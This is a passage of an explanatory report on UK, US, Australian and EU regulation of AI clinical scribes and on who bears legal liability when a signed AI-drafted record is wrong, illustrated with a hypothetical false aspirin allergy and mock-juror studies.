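The legal test is the product's intended purpose. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, or for certain other purposes. The MHRA judges this from the labelling, instructions and promotional material, including websites and sales presentations. Software doesn't become a medical device just because it is used in a clinic or built on a language model.

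The MHRA illustrates the test with nine examples:

| | What the product does | The clinician's part | Device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes the consultation | Reviews and corrects the transcript | No |
| 2 | Summarises the consultation | Reviews and edits the summary before it enters the record | No |
| 3 | Sorts details into problem lists, medication lists or order sets | Accepts or rejects each entry | No |
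| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | Reviews the codes | No |
| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary, possibly using the patient's record | Reviews and edits the draft | No |
| 6 | Summarises, and offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Reviews and edits the summary | Yes |
| 7 | Does exactly what product 2 does, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | As for product 2 | Yes |
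| 8 | Saves its transcripts to the record, decides which tests are needed and orders them | None | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses from dictation and test results | Reviews the suggestions, perhaps without seeing the reasoning | Yes |

A clinician reviews the output in all five examples that are not devices, but also in examples 6 and 9, which are devices because the software suggests diagnoses. Clinician review therefore doesn't keep a product outside device law if the maker has given it a medical purpose.

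The software in example 7 is identical to the scribe in example 2, and the clinician can check its summaries just as easily. It becomes a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A device falls into Class IIa if its maker claims that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks, so the company would probably need certification from an outside body. A competitor selling the same software without such claims would not.

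A maker can't avoid medical device regulation by adding a disclaimer. In example 6, the company says its product doesn't give clinical suggestions and warns users that the insights don't replace ordinary diagnosis. The MHRA disregards both statements because the feature and the sales material contradict them. It also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk, after better design and other protective measures.

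It's less clear whether a product needs clinician review to stay outside device law. Only example 8 lacks review, and that product also orders tests, which is the main reason the MHRA gives for calling it a device. None of the nine examples is a scribe that files unreviewed summaries and does nothing else. On a strict reading of the test, such a product might not be a device, since filing a note doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. Relying on this would be risky for a company, because the MHRA mentions review in every example it says is not a device.

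In all of these examples, the maker expects clinicians to review the drafts. The MHRA doesn't ask the maker to show that clinicians read them or how many errors they catch.

Errors don't change a product's status either, because the MHRA holds that unintended output doesn't in itself give a product a new purpose. This would apply if a scribe in Britain wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes, as the one at UC Davis did, even though showing the clinician a diagnosis nobody had made resembles what the software in example 6 does. The MHRA expects makers to design against invented content, but its guidance doesn't cover the safe use of products that aren't devices.

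### The case for leaving scribes out

The MHRA's legal argument is that documenting a clinical conversation is not in itself a medical act, however useful the document may be. It compares an AI scribe to software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The summary could well affect a patient's treatment, but the software is only meant to record what the experts said.

In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA also give policy reasons for the guidance. They say it reflects the National Commission's call for a clear approach proportionate to risk, and they cite the government's ambition to make the NHS the world's most AI-enabled health system. NHS England plans national support for scribes, starting in outpatient clinics, where it hopes the time saved will allow more appointments.

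The trade association techUK welcomed the decision. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) argues that most scribes are administrative tools, and that treating them as devices was always a cautious, temporary position. It also objects to putting identical requirements on a scribe and on software that diagnoses from images. This objection exaggerates the burden, because device law already has classes, and a scribe registered in Class I didn't face the outside certification that software in Class IIa does. techUK's better point is that hospitals can still require device status when they buy, so a cautious hospital can keep the old standard.

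Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe vendor Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that regulation isn't the missing safeguard and that clinicians need training to read the output critically. His employer benefits if others accept this, though that doesn't make it wrong. Training is probably worthwhile but unlikely to be enough, since the clinicians in the test by Bedi and colleagues knew they were looking for omissions and still found only half of them.

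### The Royal College of Physicians' objections

The Royal College of Physicians disputes that summarising is merely clerical. Its main argument is that a scribe has to select what is important enough to include, which requires a judgement about relevance and meaning. The College calls the products "inference machines" and argues that if a summary then informs a diagnosis or a treatment, the software is in effect supporting clinical decisions.

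This is a convincing description of the software. In the census by Fox and colleagues, one product repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had given the patient. That is a decision about what matters, and the next doctor to read the note would have to work without the diagnosis. The MHRA doesn't really deny this. It accepts that a summary can be valuable for clinical decisions, but it bases its own decision on what the maker intends the product for. The College is therefore partly disagreeing with the law, although NHS England's earlier guidance suggests that the same law could be read more strictly.

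The College also objects that similar products could face different rules depending on how their makers market them, and Example 7 confirms this. The MHRA could reply that a doctor who has read that a scribe "guides diagnosis" may trust it more, so the claim adds some risk. That explains why a product advertised this way should face stricter rules, but not why one sold without the claim should face none when its notes contain the same errors.

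In its third objection, the College expects more of the responsibility to fall on individual clinicians and on trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, if a scribe leaves out something relevant and a patient comes to harm. A medical device's manufacturer has a legal duty to keep monitoring the product after selling it. That duty doesn't apply if the product isn't a device, so a hospital has to get the same commitment through its contract.

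BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that other doctors and patient advocates share the concern and were dismayed by the decision, partly because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. Experts also told the journal that scribes remove sounds the software treats as nonessential before transcribing. Any relevant information removed at that stage will be missing from both the transcript and the note.

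The College's fear that the decision will leave the NHS with a patchwork of tools that don't connect to electronic patient records is a weaker argument, because NHS England tells hospitals to buy products that do connect, whether or not they are medical devices.

Device status had also achieved less than people might assume. The MHRA collects reports of problems with devices through its Yellow Card scheme. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers, found that the scheme had received five reports about AI scribes in the 12 months to early May, concerning incorrect information, failures to save files and patient consent. When the journal looked up the 23 suppliers then on NHS England's registry, the reporting website listed only three of them. The MHRA added the other 20 after the journal asked.

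Five reports in a year can't reflect how often scribes make errors. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot found an error with a high risk of harm in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. Most clinicians presumably correct such errors without thinking of them as faults in a medical device.

### What Healthwatch England found

Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, has collected cases in which clinicians missed errors made by AI scribes. It began its research after patients told local Healthwatch organisations that scribes were putting mistakes in their records. It published the results on 16 July 2026, two weeks before the MHRA's decision, and the national press reported them at the end of August.

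Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a poll and a short survey. YouGov polled a nationally representative sample of 4,039 adults in April. Separately, 44 people chose to describe their own experiences in the survey. The poll is good evidence of public opinion, but the 44 accounts can't show how common errors are, because people with a complaint are more likely to come forward.

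Stanciuc describes a patient who was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped "null". Another summary recorded that a doctor had told the patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

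Patients often noticed such mistakes when the clinician hadn't. One person who received a wrong diagnosis spotted it because they worked in healthcare, but someone without that background might have believed it. Another respondent, who has a communication disability, found that the AI-generated notes didn't match what they had meant to say. Healthwatch heard from one patient whose clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. It accepts that nobody yet knows whether scribes make records better or worse overall.

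In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its accuracy. Most patients have no way of knowing whether that check happened, and many may not know there was a draft to check. Of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used, which could mean that there wasn't one or that nobody told them. Support for the NHS rollout was 38% and opposition 37%, but strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by almost two to one.

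Healthwatch wants regulators to set out consistently what clinicians must do to check a summary, and how. The MHRA's guidance doesn't cover this, as its examples mention review but don't describe what an adequate review involves.

### What a hospital must still do

A hospital that buys a scribe still has many duties, most of which apply whether or not the product is a medical device. The NHS's clinical safety standards require the supplier to produce a safety case for the product and the hospital to produce one for how it will use the product. The hospital's safety case includes a hazard log and a plan for monitoring the hazards, and NHS England tells hospitals to put a clinical safety officer in charge. These requirements also apply to pilots, which can last no more than four months.

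NHS England tells hospitals to get an error rate from the supplier, which should include results from the kind of clinicians who will use the product. After installation, the hospital should keep auditing its notes and compare its findings with the supplier's. It must collect and analyse this data independently of the manufacturer. This is probably the most useful requirement, because it's the only one that could reveal how many errors remain after sign-off, provided the hospital has kept some recordings.

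Being on the registry is a poor substitute for these checks because suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks that the paperwork is complete. It doesn't endorse any of the products.

Hospitals must also make sure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. This probably rules out scribes that file notes without review, whatever their status under device law. Boards must make sure that staff know the drafts may contain mistakes and that the hospital has considered automation bias. NHS England doesn't tell boards how to check whether clinicians read what they approve, or set a minimum reading time.

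A scribe can also become a medical device after the hospital has bought it. If the vendor adds a button that suggests diagnoses, the product moves from example 2 to example 6. The MHRA expects makers to reassess their products with every change, but NHS England tells hospitals to do their own assessment rather than rely on the supplier's. Contracts should give the hospital the right to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the vendor updates the AI model. An update could change the kinds of mistakes a scribe makes without changing what the clinician sees on screen.

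The rules may change again. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has opened an inquiry into the use of AI scribes in hospitals. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, work on the technology has focused more on efficiency than safety, and ways of reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks. The inquiry's report is due in summer 2027.

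The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government has yet to respond. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they include staged authorisation for new AI models, with close supervision at first. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices and a public way to look up their safety records. But the MHRA no longer considers a scribe that only summarises to be an AI-enabled medical device. Unless the government widens the definition, the monitoring and safety records would not cover the products that most clinicians use to draft notes.

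### Australia and the United States

Australia makes much the same distinction. In January 2026 its device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, considered an AI scribe a medical device if it suggested a diagnosis or treatment the clinician hadn't mentioned, but not if it only transcribed or summarised.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support from the definition of a device. It also excludes software for certain electronic records that health professionals have created or reviewed, as long as the maker doesn't intend the software to analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only drafts notes therefore probably falls outside the FDA's remit.

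American law is more explicit about the clinician's review. Software that makes recommendations can stay outside device law only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The MHRA makes a similar point in example 9, where the clinician may see a suggested diagnosis with little or no reasoning. Neither country applies this idea to an ordinary summary, although a doctor who can't see the transcript can check the summary only against memory.

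American hospitals also have little outside evidence to go on when they choose a scribe. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2026 that there were few independent studies of the products' accuracy.

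## Who answers in law for a signed record that is wrong

Suppose a 60-year-old man tells his family doctor that he has no allergies. A door slams as he answers, and the AI scribe's draft lists an allergy to aspirin. The doctor signs the note that evening. Eight months later the man has a heart attack. An emergency doctor sees the allergy in his chart and doesn't give him aspirin, and the man dies. Fox and colleagues found almost the same error in one of their test notes.

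The man's family could sue the doctor who signed the note, the emergency doctor, the hospital that employs both doctors and chose the AI scribe, and the company that sells the scribe. According to AJMC (2026), no US federal statute generally assigns part of the responsibility to an AI system, so ordinary malpractice rules apply. These are mostly state law, and they usually require four elements: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached that duty, the breach caused an injury, and the law recognises the injury as harm. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* (Unutzer) applies these elements to AI scribes.

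### The doctor who signed

Duty is easy to establish, because the man was the doctor's patient and Unutzer writes that courts across the US have held doctors to a professional duty to prepare competent records. Using a scribe doesn't change this, because the signature identifies the doctor responsible for the note.

Breach is harder to prove, because the family has to show not only that the note was wrong but that the doctor took less care than a reasonably careful doctor would have. Signing without reading is probably enough. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, the defence can argue that careful people often miss such errors. In the test by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians with the source in front of them removed or rewrote only 47% of the sentences containing invented content.

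The family can reply that an allergy is one short line, that a false one is dangerous, and that the man's chart had never listed one before. It can also cite CMS's guidance for hospital inspectors, under which the signer should verify that the entry is accurate. The family probably has the better argument. Even if most doctors skim their drafts, a court could find skimming careless. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a new summary on malpractice, which Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes as a move away from strict reliance on customary practice.

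Proving any of this may be difficult once the clinic has deleted the recording. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, published in August 2026, notes that there are no established standards for audit trails showing how a note was produced. The family may have to rely on the earlier chart or a half-empty bottle of aspirin in the man's bathroom. Those would show that the entry was false, but not whether the doctor read it. A log showing that the note was open for four seconds would be much more useful. Without the first draft, the doctor would also find it hard to prove that the false allergy came from the software.

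Causation is where this claim could easily fail. The family must first show that the note led the emergency doctor to withhold aspirin, which that doctor can confirm. It must then show that aspirin would have saved the man. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 patients in his condition die without aspirin and 95 die with it, which is close to the benefit that a large trial found in the 1980s. Aspirin would have saved 25 of the 120 who died:

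25 / 120 ≈ 21%

Courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the harm, and 21% is well short of that. Some states let a family claim for a lost chance of survival instead. If full damages were $1 million, this family would get about $208,000 under the simplest version of that rule. In a state without such a rule, it might get nothing, however careless the clinician was in signing. Causation would be much easier to prove for an error like the one in the Juno case, where staff gave ten times the intended dose of insulin.

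The last element, harm, is obvious here because the man died. If the emergency doctor had asked him about the allergy and given the aspirin anyway, there would have been no injury and no malpractice claim, although the note and signature would have been the same. Unutzer concludes that the risk of liability from any one visit is low, because the software must make a significant error, the doctor must miss it, and the error must hurt someone. Over many thousands of visits, some significant errors will go unnoticed and hurt someone.

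### The emergency doctor

The emergency doctor also owed the man a duty of care. Whether they breached it depends on whether he was conscious. If he was awake, a careful doctor would probably have asked what happens when he takes aspirin, since people often describe an upset stomach as an allergy. If he was unconscious, it was reasonable to trust a signed entry in the chart, because emergency medicine would be more dangerous if doctors routinely ignored recorded allergies.

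The family doctor might argue that the emergency doctor should have checked. This could reduce the family doctor's share of the blame but probably wouldn't remove it, because anyone who signs an allergy entry can foresee that colleagues will act on it. Unutzer thinks the risk is highest where clinicians don't know the patient and depend on earlier notes, which is the case in most emergency departments.

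### The hospital

The family can hold the hospital liable in two ways. One is vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for its employees' negligence. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that in England the court must first find the clinician negligent. The employer then pays, so the family has a defendant with money, but the finding of fault is still against the clinician.

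The family can also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for example in how it trained staff. *The new malpractice frontier* also lists validation and auditing among the hospital's duties. The research on how often clinicians catch errors would help the family. A hospital that books 20 visits a day, leaves no time for review and never audits its notes can't easily defend sign-off as an adequate safeguard.

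A family's lawyer would probably still start with the doctor. Lawton and colleagues point out that negligence is easier to establish against the last clinician involved, and takes less evidence. To prove that a hospital's whole system was unsafe, the lawyer needs internal documents and expert witnesses.

### The vendor

Vendors try to limit their liability by contract. In KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), a doctor working in psychiatry lists phrases that recur in the terms of clinical AI products, including "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions". The dead man never agreed to those terms, so they alone shouldn't stop his family from suing the vendor.

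The contract between the hospital and the vendor matters more when the defendants divide the damages. Suppose a court awards a family $1 million, finds the vendor 20% at fault, and applies a rule that lets the family collect the full sum from any defendant. If the family collects it from the hospital, the hospital could ordinarily try to recover $200,000 from the vendor, but it may have signed away that right. In other contracts, the vendor promises to indemnify the hospital, meaning to cover its losses. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that these contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement is more common.

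To sue the vendor directly, the family would probably use product liability and argue that the scribe had a defective design or inadequate warnings. The design argument is a good one because the software supplied an answer it couldn't pick up, where a human transcriptionist would have left a blank. But American courts haven't settled whether software is a product for this purpose.

The vendor would answer that it had warned doctors to check every draft. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for drugs and medical devices, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed for *The new malpractice frontier*, expects this doctrine to leave much of the risk from AI devices with physicians. It's unclear whether courts would extend the doctrine to software that only writes notes.

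Gerke, Simon and Roman (2025), in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, note that current AI scribes aren't regulated medical devices in the US, so the family has no regulator's file of safety tests to consult. But the scribe's vendor also has no FDA authorisation to use as a defence. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana case that didn't directly involve AI, a court considered whether a manufacturer could use the FDA's authorisation of its device to block injury claims.

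An English family would find it even harder to hold the vendor liable. According to Lawton and colleagues, software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Even if the software does count, the court judges whether it was defective when it was supplied, so later updates are irrelevant. The family could instead try to prove that the vendor was negligent, but that is expensive, and the vendor holds most of the evidence.

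### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. Manufacturers are liable under it for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and Inside Privacy confirms that it covers AI and other software. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

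If the man had lived in France and his doctor had used a scribe sold after that date, his family wouldn't need to prove that the vendor had been careless. They would still have to show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but with more help from the court. According to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, claimants get better access to the company's evidence, and a court can sometimes presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the company proves otherwise. The family could also still sue the doctor, because the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves national claims based on fault in place.

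The vendor could argue that a draft with mistakes isn't defective, since everyone knows drafts contain mistakes and the instructions tell doctors to check. It could also use the same figures on aspirin to rebut any presumption that the false allergy caused the death. Because the start date depends on when the product went on the market, lawyers will probably argue about scribes that hospitals bought earlier and vendors have since updated.

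Some member states may miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for adopting the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to *Transposition Time*, by the law firm CMS. Once it complies, a family there should have a much better claim against a scribe vendor than a family in England.

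### What medical boards require

The family could also complain to the state medical board, which licenses doctors. The board can discipline a doctor for a bad record even if the family can't prove that aspirin would have saved the man, but it doesn't award compensation. Failure to keep adequate records was a basis for 6% of US boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

Delegates from the 70 member boards of the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. The report holds physicians ultimately responsible for the AI they use and accountable for any resulting harm. It warns that records made by AI scribes without proper oversight may be inaccurate, and that the physician will "likely be accountable" if a patient is hurt. Physicians still have a duty to review these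 records for accuracy.

No group of reviewers in the published tests has met this standard, if it is read literally. FSMB also wants hospitals to train doctors, show them performance reports and regularly review how well clinical decision tools work. It asks developers to build tools that boards can audit. But boards have no authority over hospitals' purchasing or vendors' designs, so in practice they can enforce only the part addressed to doctors. The report isn't binding, though JD Supra advises providers to take note of it because the boards that wrote it regulate physicians.

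Lawton and colleagues cite NHS England's 2022 guidance on AI, under which a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

### Texas Senate Bill 1188

Texas has gone further and put a duty to review AI-made records into law, but legislators weakened the duty twice before passing it. The first version is in Kolkhorst's *S.B. No. 1188*. The second row of the table comes from a Texas Legislature summary of the House version. A later Texas Legislature amendment introduced the final wording.

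| Version | Uses of AI it covers | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | "Diagnostic or other purposes" | Check that the information is accurate before entering it in the record |
| House version | Diagnostic purposes | Review all records created with AI to ensure that the data are accurate |
| As enacted | Diagnostic purposes | Review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for records |

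The first version would clearly have covered the aspirin entry, but the enacted version may not, because a scribe that only writes up a conversation arguably isn't used for diagnosis. A doctor whose scribe also suggests diagnoses would have to comply.

Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and licensing agencies can discipline anyone with three or more violations. The law doesn't compensate patients, though a family's lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful doctor does. California's AB 3030, by contrast, doesn't require notice for AI-written messages that a clinician has reviewed.

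### Why there are no verdicts yet

No court appears to have decided a claim like the dead man's. *The new malpractice frontier* quotes Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, who knew of no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central. Nearly a year later, Healthcare Dive found no public cases tied to AI scribes, though Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer quoted there, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". There is also no known published disciplinary case against a doctor over an AI-drafted note.

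One reason is that doctors began using AI scribes widely only in 2025 and 2026, and malpractice suits often take years. Another is that few claims produce a verdict. AMA (2026) cites a study of 6,779 closed claims by adults treated in US emergency departments or urgent care. About 66% were dropped, dismissed or withdrawn, and only 7.6% went to trial, where juries found for the defendant 92.6% of the time. That leaves about 38 verdicts against doctors or hospitals, or roughly one for every 180 claims. Most of the other 26% or so presumably settled, usually out of public view.

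Patients may also not know that software was involved. According to Gerke and Simon, doctors probably have no general duty under informed consent law to tell patients about an AI scribe, although recording laws often require permission to record. A family that learns only that the emergency doctor withheld aspirin will complain about that doctor. If the case settles, the insurer may file it under delayed treatment, so nobody will count it as an AI claim.

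Existing insurance data don't help much. Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* reports that claims involving AI tools rose 14% from 2022 to 2024, but that figure covers AI of every kind, and AI use also grew over that period.

Most lawsuits involving scribes are about privacy. According to de Marco, the complaint against Sharp HealthCare includes an estimate that the provider may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. A lawyer can bring one case on behalf of all of them because they have much the same grievance. A malpractice lawyer has to find a patient injured by a specific error, seriously enough that the damages would pay for expert witnesses.

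Doctors still have reason to check their insurance before the first malpractice case arrives. Srivastava said that The Doctors Company had no exclusion for AI but that some insurers were adding riders for practices that rely on it heavily, often limiting cover to FDA-approved uses. A scribe that isn't a medical device has no FDA approval, so a badly worded rider could leave a doctor uninsured for errors in the notes it drafts.

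### What mock jurors decided

Without real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. The best-known experiments are about radiologists who missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues recruited more than 1,300 people. They used two lawsuits, over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality, and varied what participants read about AI.

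In a follow-up published in March 2026, 282 new participants read about another missed brain bleed. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone who is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the other half that the radiologist had looked twice, before and after seeing it.

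The figures below are for the brain bleed cases. The 2026 figures come from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

| Study | What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist missed the bleed; no mention of AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, with a figure for how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
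| 2025 | The AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found it; the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| 2026 | The AI found it; the radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse after missing a bleed that the AI found. Telling people the error rate helped the radiologist, probably because it reminded them that even good readers miss things.

Reading the scan twice brought the share of jurors siding with the patient back to about the level without AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, though the figures give 41%. Either way, the effect is large and unlikely to be chance.

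But the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient suffered the same brain damage, so the second version only sounded more careful. In the mammogram experiment led by Pesapane, forming an opinion first made little difference. Double reading may therefore do more to protect a hospital's radiologists in court than to protect its patients.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that the penalty for disagreeing with AI will push radiologists to accept its findings, leading to unnecessary tests that patients and insurers pay for. This pressure could grow as the software improves. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* discusses the possibility that AI will become part of the standard of care, which would put doctors at risk if they ignore it.

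People don't seem to punish doctors merely for following AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians considered a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

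When the AI recommended standard care, Americans rated the doctor 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were nearly the same, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. The German physicians' ratings followed much the same pattern. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on experts the judge appoints, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

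These results shouldn't give much reassurance to a doctor who signed a false allergy entry, because careful doctors can disagree about a dose, but whether the patient had an allergy is a question of fact. None of the experiments includes a doctor who signed a wrong AI-drafted note, and real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. A new experiment could easily test such a case, varying whether the doctor had read the note and whether participants learned how many errors reviewers normally miss. Judging by how error rates affected Bernstein's participants, learning how many errors reviewers miss might make people more lenient toward the doctor. It might also make them harsher on the hospital.

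### Whether the signer should bear the loss

Scholars who apply economics to law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most easily, because that gives them a reason to prevent it. The doctor who signs is an obvious candidate. The family doctor in the example was in the room, heard the man say he had no allergies, and could have deleted the line in two seconds. Many people in medicine agree. Patient Safety Learning's *Who owns ambient AI documentation errors?* (2026) summarises interviews with hospitals' chief medical information officers, most of whom regard the clinician as the final checkpoint. In focus groups that Gerke's team held with 18 American and European surgeons, most also thought they were ultimately responsible.

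Lawton and colleagues disagree. They call the clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine, because the clinician absorbs the blame for a system other people designed, bought and installed. They build on Madeleine Elish, who in 2019 described the nearest human operator as a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash. They give the example of many Tesla collisions in which Autopilot handed control back less than a second before impact. The driver had no time to react but could still be liable.

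The measured catch rates don't fully support either side. In the test by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians found only about half of the omissions, and a full check of a day's notes would take hours. This counts against the claim that the signer is the person who can most easily prevent every error, because careful signers should then catch most errors with reasonable effort. The threat of lawsuits won't give doctors more time to check, because the hospital sets the schedule.

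But signers can catch some errors, even if the liability sink argument can seem to imply otherwise. Results in that test varied widely between the three clinicians, so skill or effort probably matters, though the sample is too small to prove it. Some doctors in the dictation study signed notes that still contained the transcriptionist's question marks, which they could have caught by reading the notes. If signers faced no liability at, all more of them might stop reading before they sign.

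The comparison with Autopilot also fits some uses of AI better than others. Lawton and colleagues were writing mainly about software that recommends treatment for reasons the clinician can't inspect. A doctor who signs a scribe's note was present for the conversation and can spot a false sentence without knowing how the software works. Radiologists are in a harder position because software that misses a cancer can make them more likely to miss it too, as Taib and colleagues found. It seems unfair to blame a radiologist alone for a lapse the software helped cause.

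A fairer approach would assign responsibility according to the type of error. Spending ten seconds on the allergies and medicines in each note takes just over three minutes a day for 20 patients, so it's reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for skipping that check. It's less reasonable when the note omits a detail from a long conversation, because finding such omissions reliably takes time that only the hospital can provide. The vendor was best placed to prevent the invented allergy, because it could have programmed the scribe to mark the answer as inaudible. That would have helped every doctor who uses the product, but a vendor that never pays for such errors has less reason to do it.

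### Proposals for sharing liability

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it is unclear who in the US should set the rules for medical AI, validate the software and pay when it goes wrong. Several proposals would make hospitals and vendors pay more of the cost.

Smith and Fotheringham, cited by Lawton and colleagues, propose a common insurance fund in which clinicians and software companies would pool the risk, with premiums based on actuaries' estimates. The man's family could then be paid without first having to work out whether the doctor or the software was more at fault. They would still need to show that the false allergy contributed to his death, unless the fund relaxed that rule too.

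Premiums would reward safer products only if insurers could measure which ones were safer. They can't yet do that for AI scribes, because the measured error rate depends so heavily on the reviewer's instructions. If every vendor paid the same premium, the careful ones would subsidise the rest.

Another approach would treat the software as a member of the clinical team. Its mistakes would count as those of whoever "employs" it, which could be the hospital or the software company. The family would have a defendant able to pay even if no human had been careless. But courts would need a standard for judging the software, and Lawton and colleagues ask whether it should be that of a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI system. They note that a company arguing for the lower standard would be admitting that its product is worse than a doctor.

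*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favours shared strict liability, in which several parties pay without anyone having to prove fault. This would compensate more patients, probably at less legal expense. But a hospital that audits its notes would pay as much for each error as one that doesn't, so auditing would benefit it only by reducing the number of errors it pays for.

Even without new legislation, a large health system can refuse to buy an AI scribe unless the vendor agrees to indemnify it for invented content, keeps the first draft and the edit log, and lets the hospital preserve recordings when a patient is harmed. A small practice has much less bargaining power and will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms.
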